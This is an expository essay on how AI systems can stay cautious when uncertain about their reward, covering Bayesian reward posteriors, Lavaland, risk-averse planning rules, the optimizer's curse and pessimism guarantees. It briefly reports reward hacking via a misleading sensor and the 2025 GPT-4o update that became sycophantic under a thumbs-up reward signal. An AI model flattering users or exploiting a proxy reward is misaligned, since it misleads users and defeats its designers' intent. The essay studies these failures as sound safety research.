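# Does caution under reward uncertainty hold up at deployment?

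## What does it mean for a system to be uncertain about its reward?

A reward function assigns scores to states of the world, to actions or to outputs. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, engineers use a reward function to express a task, and the system looks for a policy, or way of choosing actions, that collects the highest total score. People seldom manage to write down everything they care about, and a system that searches well will find high-scoring behaviour whether or not anyone wanted it. One response is to give the system many candidate reward functions, each with a probability, and to make it act carefully where the probable candidates disagree.

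*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot and its engineer, Alice. Alice wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and defines the reward on that system's output. The deployed robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. The perception system has no category for lava, so its output there is meaningless, and so is the reward computed from it. If that reward happens to be high, the robot will drive into the lava.

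The story involves two reward functions. The true reward is the scoring rule that would capture what Alice wants, and it penalises lava heavily. The proxy reward is the rule she gave the robot, and its value on lava is accidental. Both rewards lead to the same routes on grass and dirt, so no amount of testing there would have shown Alice her mistake.

### From evidence to a posterior

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the approach with three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: an AI system's only objective is to realise human preferences, the system is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. The system starts with a prior, P(r), which gives a probability to each reward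 function r before any evidence arrives. It then receives data D about what people want. For each r it works out the likelihood, P(D | r), which is how probable those data would be if r were the true reward. The result is the posterior:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / P(D)

The denominator is the same for every r and only makes the probabilities add up to one. A reward function therefore gains probability when the data are more likely under it than under the alternatives.

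To compute the likelihood, the system needs a model of how people choose. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people tend to choose what is better by their own true reward but make mistakes. The probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward, and a coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. Choices are random at β = 0, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this assumption covers many kinds of evidence, provided one specifies the options the person was choosing from.

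For a comparison between two routes, A and B, there are just two options, and the probability that the person prefers A is

exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the routes they could have taken. *Inverse Reward Design* introduced the idea of treating a written reward the same way. The options are then all the reward functions Alice could have written, and she is more likely to write one that produces good behaviour, judged by her true reward, in the environment she had in mind. The reward she wrote is therefore treated as evidence about what she wants rather than the definition of it.

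The robot updates its probabilities as it learns what Alice prefers. Suppose it starts with two equally probable rewards. Under one, grass is bad, and a detour along the dirt path scores 2 points more than a shortcut over the lawn. Under the other, both routes score the same. Alice prefers the detour. With β = 1, she would do so with probability 0.88 if grass is bad and 0.5 if it is not, so the probability that grass is bad rises from 0.5 to 0.64. After five such choices, it is 0.94.

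Now suppose the two candidates differ only on lava. None of the routes Alice compares crosses lava, so her choices are equally probable under both candidates. The likelihoods cancel, and the posterior equals the prior however many choices she makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to the reward that Alice wrote. A lava-avoiding reward would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so the robot has no reason to think it less likely than the one she wrote.

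Evidence about rewards usually fits several candidate reward functions, and this was the original argument for keeping a distribution over rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes an expert who keeps returning to one state. That state may be valuable in itself, or the expert may go there because it sometimes leads to one of two others that are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data, and works out which ones remain for each common type of evidence.

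Most systems in use nevertheless keep a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. Bajgar and colleagues find the same practice in the work that has brought reward learning to real-world scale, including navigation in Google Maps and autonomous driving. Part of the reason is that a full posterior takes a lot of computation, and earlier methods that computed one could handle only small problems. The method from Bajgar and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the first to learn a full posterior from raw pixels. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that the standard way of training language-model assistants on human ratings also doesn't encourage them to stay uncertain about a user's goals,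 because it rewards a single well-rated reply over a clarifying question.

### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the world

A robot can also be unsure how a journey will turn out for reasons unrelated to its reward. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a die. A player does not know which number will come up, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and may also not know the odds, because the die could be loaded, which is epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) classifies uncertainty as epistemic if additional information could reduce it, and cautions that the classification depends on the model one uses.

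Uncertainty about the reward is a lack of knowledge, not randomness in what people want. It differs from uncertainty about the world because the robot could know everything about lava, including the temperature at which its wheels melt, and still not know whether Alice minds if they do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this distinction. In this account, uncertainty about how the world works can come from missing facts, while uncertainty about the reward, which the paper calls specification uncertainty, comes only from the designer not having had time to spell out their preferences. This optimistically assumes that people could write down their preferences in full if they had long enough. The paper also takes the prior to express the designer's uncertainty, whereas most work takes it to express the system's. For the question of caution,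 the system's own probabilities are the ones that matter, because its planner uses only those.

Guarding against chance does not protect a system from uncertainty about its reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a task in which the picture on the screen and the chosen action fully determine the reward. Because nothing in the task is random, a method that guards only against bad luck offers no protection there. When a picture is unlike any in its training, the method extrapolates, just as one with no safeguards would.

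Collecting more data is not always enough, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case much like the lava problem. A hidden coin flip fixes the answer at one location, but every training example comes from another location, where the answers are random and independent of the coin. Exactly one bit of uncertainty about the first location remains however large the training set grows, though a single observation there removes it. This uncertainty is a lack of knowledge by any sensible standard, yet more of the same data will never reduce it. Similarly, another year of driving over grass would not reduce a robot's uncertainty about lava.

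### What counts as deployment

Here, deployment means acting in situations that nobody designed or trained the reward for. This includes a product with millions of users, and also a researcher's test environment if it contains something the training environment lacked. Inputs that differ in this way from the data used to design or train the reward are called out-of-distribution.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a household robot how to carry a coffee cup while keeping it away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. The demonstrations were too narrow to show which was intended. Even if a robot has understood its training scenes correctly, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush for an art class may give an arbitrary value to modelling clay.

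A language model can move out of distribution even if its surroundings stay the same. Developers commonly train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then adjust the language model to score highly on it. The judgements cover responses that the language model gave before the adjustment. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out, the adjusted model produces a different range of responses, and its new styles, lengths or loopholes may have been rare among the responses people judged. The reward model then has to extrapolate. Optimising for a high score causes this shift, and its direction depends on where the reward model errs.

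A proxy can also fail in a publicly released model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes combined to cause this, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Any doubt about the reward came from those testers. The training procedure OpenAI describes combines several weighted reward signals and pushes the model towards whatever scores highly on the combination, so the model itself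 has no reason to be cautious.

### Three conditions for caution

A system with a distribution over rewards is careful only if three conditions hold: the true reward is among the hypotheses, the posterior stays wide wherever the data carry no information, and the rule for choosing actions takes that width into account. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and the robot then drives into the lava much as it would with a single fixed reward.

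The hypotheses come first because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot do well unless the prior gives weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it. In their example, a robot represents terrain only by its red, green and blue values, and every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the three. Probably no such sum ranks grass, dirt, target and lava as Alice would. If so, every reward the robot uses to compare routes is wrong, however uncertain it is about the weights and however carefully it plans.

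Each hypothesis also includes an assumption about how reward is linked to human behaviour, and that assumption can be wrong too. Jeon and colleagues note this risk in demonstrations, where the system has to guess which options the person had. If Alice kept to the path because a fence closed off the lawn, a robot that does not know about the fence will conclude that she dislikes grass. The hypothesis class, meaning everything the system considers possible, is misspecified when it contains no correct account of how the data arose. More data may then make the system certain of a wrong reward.

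The width of the posterior depends in large part on the prior. Where the evidence has no bearing, as with lava above, the posterior is the same as the prior. For problems in which most states have negligible reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated around zero. This is sensible for filling in a map of familiar places. But on terrain that nobody has seen, a tight version of this prior makes the robot nearly sure that the terrain is harmless, even though the hypothesis class includes a lava-avoiding reward with some probability. For large neural networks, engineers rarely compute a posterior and often measure the disagreement among several separately trained networks instead. Young proves that under some training regimes this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

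The decision rule matters because the most natural one, maximising the average score, ignores the width of the posterior. Suppose a route through lava saves 2 points' worth of time, and the posterior gives equal probability to lava being worth +10 and −10. The average value of lava is zero, so a planner that maximises the average score takes the shortcut for its 2 points, as if it knew lava to be harmless. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, in general, the policy with the smallest expected loss under a distribution over rewards is the best policy for the mean reward. A planner that also considers the worse candidate avoids the lava because the shortcut could score −8.

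That result assumes a fixed distribution and a system that will learn nothing more about the reward before it acts. If the robot can stop and ask Alice, even a planner that maximises the average has a reason to do so. Suppose the way round scores 0 points. Without asking, the planner takes the shortcut and averages 2 points. With the answer, it scores 12 if lava is good and goes round for 0 if it is bad, an average of 6. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 4 points. The assistance games that Laidlaw and colleagues study rest on this incentive. In these games, a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start, and the assistant does better by finding out what it is. At deployment there is often nobody to ask, or no time, and caution then has to come from the planning itself.

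The conditions also differ in how easily an engineer can check them. An engineer can tell from a planner's code whether it ignores uncertainty, and can roughly test whether the posterior is wide on unfamiliar inputs by leaving a terrain out of training and then presenting it. A missing true reward is harder to notice because the probabilities in a posterior add up to one however poor the candidates are. A robot that gives 99 per cent to one candidate may have found the right reward or only the least bad of a wrong set.

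## How does a planner turn uncertainty about rewards into caution?

A planner compares a system's possible courses of action and picks one. Under a posterior over rewards, each course of action has many possible rewards, which the planner has to reduce to a single score.

Suppose a robot's posterior gives equal probability to three reward functions. The robot knows a path that is worth 4 points under all three. A shortcut crosses terrain that nobody thought of when designing the reward, and it is worth +12, +9 or −6 points, depending on the reward function.

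### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

As in the lava example, a planner that maximises expected reward ignores how spread out the posterior is. It scores the shortcut at its average reward, (12 + 9 − 6) / 3 = 5, and takes it.

The same holds for long plans, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares and dirt squares on a route. Write w for the weights and φ(ξ) for the features of a route ξ. Then

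E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

A planner that maximises expected reward over the whole posterior chooses the same routes as one that uses only the posterior's mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan differently because maximising expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had computed.

Sometimes the planner behaves as if it were certain of one candidate reward. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes a player who never sees the winnings from a row of slot machines, only one of which pays out. If the three machines have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being the one that pays, a player who maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time, just like a player who is sure that the first machine pays.

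### Rules that give bad candidates more weight

A cautious planner has to let the bad candidates count for more than their probability. The bluntest way is to score each route by its worst case, which is −6 for the shortcut and 4 for the path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with a set of weights w₁, w₂, … sampled from the posterior, and they describe two versions. The first finds the worst candidate for the route as a whole:

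choose ξ to maximise minᵢ Σₜ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t. The second version finds the worst candidate separately at every step:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

A planner can take the worst case over a whole route or at each step. Suppose a route has two stretches, which one candidate reward function values at +6 and −4 and another at −4 and +6. Both candidates value the whole route at 2, so its worst case is 2. Taking the worst case at each step gives −4 twice, or −8, a total that neither candidate supports. The step-by-step method is therefore more cautious, sometimes absurdly so, but it was much more reliable in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect this is because they had only a limited number of samples. The whole-route method needs a single sample that rates every dangerous terrain as bad, whereas the step-by-step method can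 rely on different samples for different terrains.

Conditional value at risk is less extreme. It averages over the worst fraction of the posterior, and the designer chooses the fraction. A fraction of one gives the ordinary mean, and as the fraction shrinks, the result approaches the worst case. In this example, the worst two thirds of the shortcut's values are 9 and −6, which average 1.5, and the planner refuses the shortcut for any fraction below seven eighths.

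The k-of-N rule used by Mohammedalamen and colleagues approximates conditional value at risk by sampling. It repeatedly draws N reward functions from the posterior and improves the policy against the k on which it does worst. As N grows, the result approaches conditional value at risk with fraction k/N, but for small N it can differ noticeably. With k = 1 and N = 2, the worse of two draws is −6 with probability 5/9, 9 with probability 3/9 and 12 with probability 1/9. This averages 1, while conditional value at risk with a fraction of one half gives −1.

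An uncertainty penalty starts from the mean and subtracts an amount that grows with the spread. The standard deviation of the shortcut's three values is about 7.9, so the mean minus one standard deviation is about −2.9. Subtracting even 0.13 standard deviations would make the planner refuse the shortcut.

| Rule | Score of the shortcut | Choice (the path scores 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 5 | shortcut |
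| Worst case | −6 | path |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | about −2.9 | path |
| Average of the worst two thirds | 1.5 | path |
| 1-of-2 | 1 | path |
| Exponential rule, b = 10 | about 1.7 | path |
| Exponential rule, b = 100 | about 4.7 | shortcut |

The rules that reject the shortcut do so for somewhat different reasons. Suppose the shortcut's value under the most favorable candidate reward rises from +12 to +30 and its other values stay the same. Its mean minus one standard deviation falls from −2.9 to −3.8 even though the shortcut has only improved, because the standard deviation counts variation above the mean as much as variation below it. The average of its worst two thirds stays at 1.5, because it leaves out the best value.

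All these rules also need an option whose reward is more certain. If the path were as uncertain as the shortcut, both would get the same penalty and the choice would not change. In the picture task from Mohammedalamen and colleagues, one action gave the same small reward throughout training. The reward predictions of separately trained networks tend to agree for that action on any picture, even an unfamiliar one, and to differ for the other actions. This gives the planner a safe option that nobody had to label as safe.

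### One formula for several rules

The last two rows of the table use a rule that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive for language models trained on human judgements. They imagine an opponent who may replace the posterior p with another distribution Q over rewards. The opponent wants the average reward to be low but pays for moving away from p. The price is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score of an action is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

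min over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q ‖ p) } = −b log E_p[exp(−r/b)]

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each reward by exp(−r/b) and rescaling, which shifts probability towards low rewards. With b = 10, the probability of the −6 candidate rises from 0.33 to 0.72. The average reward is then −1.45, and adding the opponent's penalty of 3.15 for changing the probabilities gives a score of 1.70. With b = 100, the same change would carry a larger penalty, so the probability rises only to 0.37. The score is then 4.7, and the planner takes the shortcut. It switches to this choice at about b = 32.

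As b grows without limit, the opponent cannot afford to move at all and the score becomes the mean. As b approaches zero, moving is free and the score becomes the worst case. Between these extremes, the score can be written as a series that begins

mean − variance / (2b) + …

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the later terms are all zero, so subtracting a multiple of the variance, a common uncertainty penalty, is exactly the same rule. For other distributions it is an approximation, and Hahami and colleagues show that it can fail badly when b is small. With b = 2, the shortcut scores −3.8 under the exact formula and −10.5 under the variance penalty, even though no candidate puts it below −6.

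The formula makes each rule's assumptions easier to see. Using the mean assumes the uncertainty can be ignored, using the worst case assumes the posterior's probabilities are uninformative, and the variance penalty assumes a roughly bell-shaped posterior. For distributions with long tails, where the exponential average becomes unstable, Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk instead.

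The formula doesn't determine how cautious a system should be. Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the training parameter that controls how far the language model may drift from its starting point, but they acknowledge that the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. They also derive an optimistic version, b log E[exp(r/b)], by treating reward uncertainty as an ordinary problem of Bayesian inference about which actions are optimal. With b = 10, this version gives the shortcut a score of about 7.5, above the mean. The same posterior can therefore make a planner bolder or more careful, depending on the rule.

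### The reference point

Unlike the cautious rules, maximising expected reward doesn't depend on where zero is. Suppose an engineer subtracts the shortcut's features from the features of both routes. The shortcut is now worth 0 under every candidate, and the path is worth −8, −5 and +10. The same route still scores higher under each candidate, by the same margin. The averages are now 0 for the shortcut and −1 for the path, so a planner that maximises expected reward still takes the shortcut by one point. But the worst case is now 0 for the shortcut and −8 for the path, so the worst-case planner, which had refused the shortcut, now takes it, as do planners using any of the other cautious rules in the table.

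Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that rewards are relative, so a risk-averse planner has to compare them with something. They try three baselines:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate gives it a value of zero. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else.
- **Average behaviour in training.** The zero point is the average set of features that the robot would encounter by following its proxy reward in the training environment. When in doubt, it tries to reproduce familiar behaviour.
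- **The other available routes.** For each candidate, the planner subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ, which measures how much reward is on offer under that candidate. A route's score is then the logarithm of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with that reward would choose it.

The training baseline worked best in a preliminary comparison. The researchers attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training maps, so a familiar kind of route was usually still available. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation. Choosing a baseline is in effect deciding what counts as safe, and standing still is harmless for a robot on a lawn but not for a car on a motorway.

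The problem is hard to avoid when the evidence consists of comparisons, because a comparison reveals only a difference in reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information about the second feature's weight but none about the first's. If the planner penalises uncertainty about the first action's reward on its own, the penalty can be arbitrarily large, however many comparisons people make. The penalty stays small if the planner instead penalises uncertainty about the difference between the two actions' rewards. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests measuring differences from the most common set of features in the data.

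### Why not simply maximise expected reward?

Arguably, a planner needs no special rule for caution, because the rewards should already reflect how bad an outcome is. If the shortcut might destroy the robot, its value under the pessimistic candidate should be −60, not −6. The mean is then −13, so an ordinary planner keeps to the path.

A possible reply is that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated. This is called the optimizer's curse, and a statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates it with three options that are all worth 0. Each estimate is right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages about 0.85, because choosing the highest favours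 options whose errors happen to be positive. With thirty options, it averages about 2. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results and confirmed that the effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

Smith and Winkler's remedy uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, then ranks the options by their posterior means. Suppose the true values have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 4. One option has an estimate of 6 with an error variance of 4, so its posterior mean is 3. Another has an estimate of 5 with an error variance of 1, so its posterior mean is 4. The planner chooses the second option because its estimate is more reliable. This choice looks cautious, but it follows from maximising expected reward under the posterior and requires no risk aversion.

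The *AISC team report* (2023), from a team in the AI Safety Camp research programme, applies this reasoning to proxy rewards. In one of its examples, the proxy is much noisier for some actions than for others, and the planner doesn't know which. A very high proxy score then mostly reflects noise, so the expected true reward falls back towards the prior mean at the highest scores. A planner with the correct posterior allows for this and does not favour the extreme scores. The report concludes that, with ideal beliefs, maximising expected reward is the best possible policy, and the true reward does not fall systematically short of what the planner expected.

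The shortcut's average of 5 is a posterior mean. If the posterior is right, that average already allows for the optimizer's curse, and a planner that refuses the shortcut gives up one point on average to avoid a one-in-three chance of ending up 10 points worse off than on the path. That chance matters more if the robot makes the trip often, because the uncertainty is about what people want, and the answer is the same on every trip. A hundred trips by the shortcut are worth 1,200, 900 or −600 in total, compared with 400 by the path. If the shortcut's value were instead drawn independently for each trip, the total would be close to 500. Whether to accept a lower average to avoid the possible −600 is a judgement about risk that the posterior doesn't settle.

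The other reason for extra caution is that the posterior may be wrong. If the correct probability for the −6 candidate were 0.40 instead of 0.33, with the rest shared equally, the shortcut's mean would be 3.9 and the path would be better even on average. The exponential rule can be understood as protection against such errors, with b setting how large an error it covers. The *AISC team report* predicts that no real agent will have the ideal posterior, because priors are hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation. A planner that maximises expected reward under an approximate posterior is again optimising a proxy.

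Abram Demski makes a broader objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). If every candidate reward is slightly wrong, their weighted average is also slightly wrong, and there is no obvious reason it should withstand heavy optimisation. Averaging also gives a planner little reason to hedge. In the example, two candidates gain 8 and 5 points from the shortcut, so the planner would accept any loss below 13 under the third. Demski argues that a planner could even sacrifice everything of value under the true reward in this way if that reward's probability is below one half. A commenter replied that this is correct only if the true reward is roughly proportional to resources. If it falls steeply once something essential is lost, the average also falls steeply, so the planner avoids the loss. This repeats the −60 argument, which works only if the hypothesis class includes the steep loss.

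Risk-averse planning has the same limit. The opponent in the exponential rule can make a candidate more probable but can't add one, because the penalty for moving probability to a reward that the posterior rules out is infinite. The worst case is likewise the worst of the candidates. If the shortcut is really worth −100 and no candidate puts it below −6, none of the rules in the table will account for the −100.

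### What theory promises for pessimism

The most precise guarantees for pessimism come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a version of the optimizer's curse. If the record contains a thousand trials of one action and a single trial of another, the estimate of the second action's reward is far noisier. A planner that picks the highest estimate may choose the second action only because its one trial went well.

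Their remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ from every estimate. The penalty has to be at least as large as the estimation error for every action in every state at once, with high probability. For a single decision, the guarantee then follows in three steps:

true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − Γ(best) ≥ true(best) − 2Γ(best)

The chosen action's true value is at least its penalised estimate, because the penalty is at least as large as the estimate's error. That penalised estimate is at least as high as the best action's, because the planner chose the action with the highest one. The best action's penalised estimate is at most twice its penalty below its true value, because the original estimate can be too low by at most the penalty, which is then subtracted. The planner therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however poor the data on the other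 actions. Over a longer task, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur.

A penalty of 11 covers the gap between the shortcut's estimate of 5 and its lowest candidate. The penalised score is −6, so the planner takes the path. If the shortcut is really worth 12, the planner loses 8 points, well within the guaranteed limit of 22. The guarantee rules out large losses only when the data cover the best policy well. If the best route crosses terrain absent from the data, Γ is large there and the guarantee allows a large loss.

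Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case. They don't require the record to cover every action, but they do require its rewards and outcomes to come from the environment where the policy will operate. This is a serious restriction for reward uncertainty, because if the recorded rewards come from a proxy, the theorem guarantees a good score only on the proxy.

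Zhu and colleagues study a problem closer to this one, in which the system learns its reward from people's comparisons. Their pessimistic planner treats every reward close enough to the best-fitting one as plausible, and scores each policy by the lowest value any of these rewards gives it. When rewards are linear, this is equivalent to subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the policy's estimated reward. They construct a case with four actions in which a planner that optimises the best-fitting reward has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic planner's loss shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

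The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, that people choose according to the Boltzmann model, and that the data cover the best policy. The first two assumptions mean that the hypothesis class contains the true reward and the correct model of human choice. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network, and they point to approximations such as keeping the trained model close to the original.

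Caution does not have to lower the average reward. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, prove that a policy that changes less where reward estimates are noisy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the policy it started from. In a simulation where some estimates were much noisier than others, both policies earned about 4.64 on average, but the cautious policy's results had a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary policy. When all the estimates were about equally noisy, the two policies performed similarly. The proof assumes that each estimate's error is independent of the others and zero on average, so it does not cover errors that push many estimates in the same direction.

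In all three papers, the planner without pessimism uses raw estimates, which are subject to the optimizer's curse. The penalty partly serves to correct for this, a correction that a posterior mean would already include. The theorems do not show that adding a penalty would raise the average reward of a planner with a correct posterior, and the shortcut example shows that a penalty can lower it.

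## Do cautious planners avoid dangers that were missing from training?

The guarantees for pessimism are weakest where data are missing, which is where an unforeseen danger would be. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether a cautious planner avoids such a danger. They have run them since 2017, mostly in simulated worlds simple enough that anyone can tell careful behaviour from reckless behaviour.

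### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned Alice's story into a gridworld, a simulated map of square cells, which they named Lavaland. The robot starts from the reward Alice wrote and works out which true rewards could have led her to write it. Let v be the weights she wrote and w the weights of a candidate true reward. F(v) stands for the average feature totals of the routes a robot would take in the training world if it optimised v. The observation model is

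P(v | w) = exp(β w · F(v)) / Z(w)

The product w · F(v) is the true reward that v would earn in training, and β again sets how reliable Alice is. No training route crosses lava, so the lava total in F(v) is always zero and the lava weight in w does not affect the product.

The difficult part is Z(w), the sum of exp(β w · F(v′)) over every reward v′ that Alice could have written. Each term requires planning routes for another reward, and there are infinitely many rewards. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for candidates that score everything highly. Adding 100 points to every route doesn't make a candidate a better explanation of Alice's choice, and the division cancels those extra points.

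Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of rewards, plans for each and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over rewards Alice could have written with a sum over routes the robot could have taken. This amounts to treating the behaviour her written reward produces as if she had demonstrated it β times. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the more of these imaginary demonstrations it counts.

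The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, and the researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed on every terrain in training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for the lava if that reward relies on the first sensor. A reward based on the second sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot considers both rewards and goes to a target on which the sensors agree. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both of these simple versions.

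The more realistic versions had no feature for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. Alice collected 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target and fitted a linear reward to them, with +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava had its own distribution, and because Alice had no examples of it, the reward it received was a matter of chance. The cautious robot did about as well in these versions as in the simple ones. Three familiar terrains constrain the reward's 50 weights only loosely, so many rewards that fit the training behaviour equally well give lava a low score.

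Results were worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The classifier has to give lava one of these three labels, and it has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell on the map as a target. This misleads a robot that takes the reward literally. Using the classifier also made inference harder for the cautious robot, because its candidate rewards were linear in the 50 numbers while the classifier's output was not. The robot had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the labels and work out how uncertain that reward was.

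### Learning when to ask for help

Lavaland's candidate rewards are weighted sums of features. Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead used an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks, each with its own random starting point and its own ordering of the training data. The results come from the 2021 version of their paper; they published a revised version in October 2025.

The agents trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. For each picture, an agent could name one of the ten digits or ask for help. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and asking for help always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the agents 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 of letters. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures and guessed a digit for the rest.

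The most risk-averse agent used the 1-of-20 rule, planning against the worst of 20 sampled networks. When it planned for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing and 68 per cent of the letters. The letters it did not ask about were ones like o, s and z, which look like 0, 5 and 2. It asked for help on only 2 per cent of digit images it had not seen before, so it was not asking indiscriminately.

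The agent was much less cautious when it made one plan for all the pictures together. Under the same rule, it asked for help on 29 per cent of the clothing and about 6 per cent of the letters. An agent planning for a single boot guards against the network that predicts the lowest reward for that boot, but with 10,000 pictures it guards against the network that predicts the lowest reward on average, which may still predict high rewards for many of them. Taking the worst case at each step differs in the same way from taking it over a whole route. This matters in practice because a system that works out its policy in advance, for many situations at once, is closer to the 29 per cent condition than to the 89 per cent one.

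The agent can recognise asking for help as safe because the networks agree on its constant reward, even when the picture shows a boot. Training explains this agreement. If it favours small weights even slightly, as it commonly does, the simplest way for a network to predict a constant is to shrink the final weights for that action towards zero and store 0.25 in the constant term, so that the prediction no longer depends on the picture.

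Caution required enough training data. In a variant with slightly noisy rewards, the researchers trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digits, and making the rule more risk-averse no longer produced caution. The networks had not seen enough examples to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward. With 10 per cent of the digits, caution returned and was stronger than with the full set.

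Two other variants made the safe choice harder to find. In one, there was no help action, and naming digit a earned a + 1 points if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 points if wrong. Any blind guess among ten equally likely digits would lose 0.1 points on average, but the possible gains and losses were smaller for low digits. On clothing, the risk-averse agents consistently chose lower digits than the other agents did. In the other variant, a signal in the input showed whether help was available, and asking for help when it was unavailable was the worst possible action. The risk-averse agents asked often when help was available and never when it was not.

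This last variant also shows that caution can reduce accuracy on familiar inputs. The most risk-averse agent, planning for one picture at a time with help available, labelled 84 per cent of unseen digits correctly, compared with 99 per cent for an agent that averaged over the networks. The researchers defined no true reward for clothing and letters, so they could count how often an agent was careful with those pictures but not whether being careful improved its results.

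### Unfamiliar roads

Driving carefully takes many decisions, unlike asking for help, which takes one. To test this kind of caution, Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a small driving world with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. The car could go faster than its driver could see ahead. It earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost 2 points for each ditch space it drove over. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice its speed. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road.

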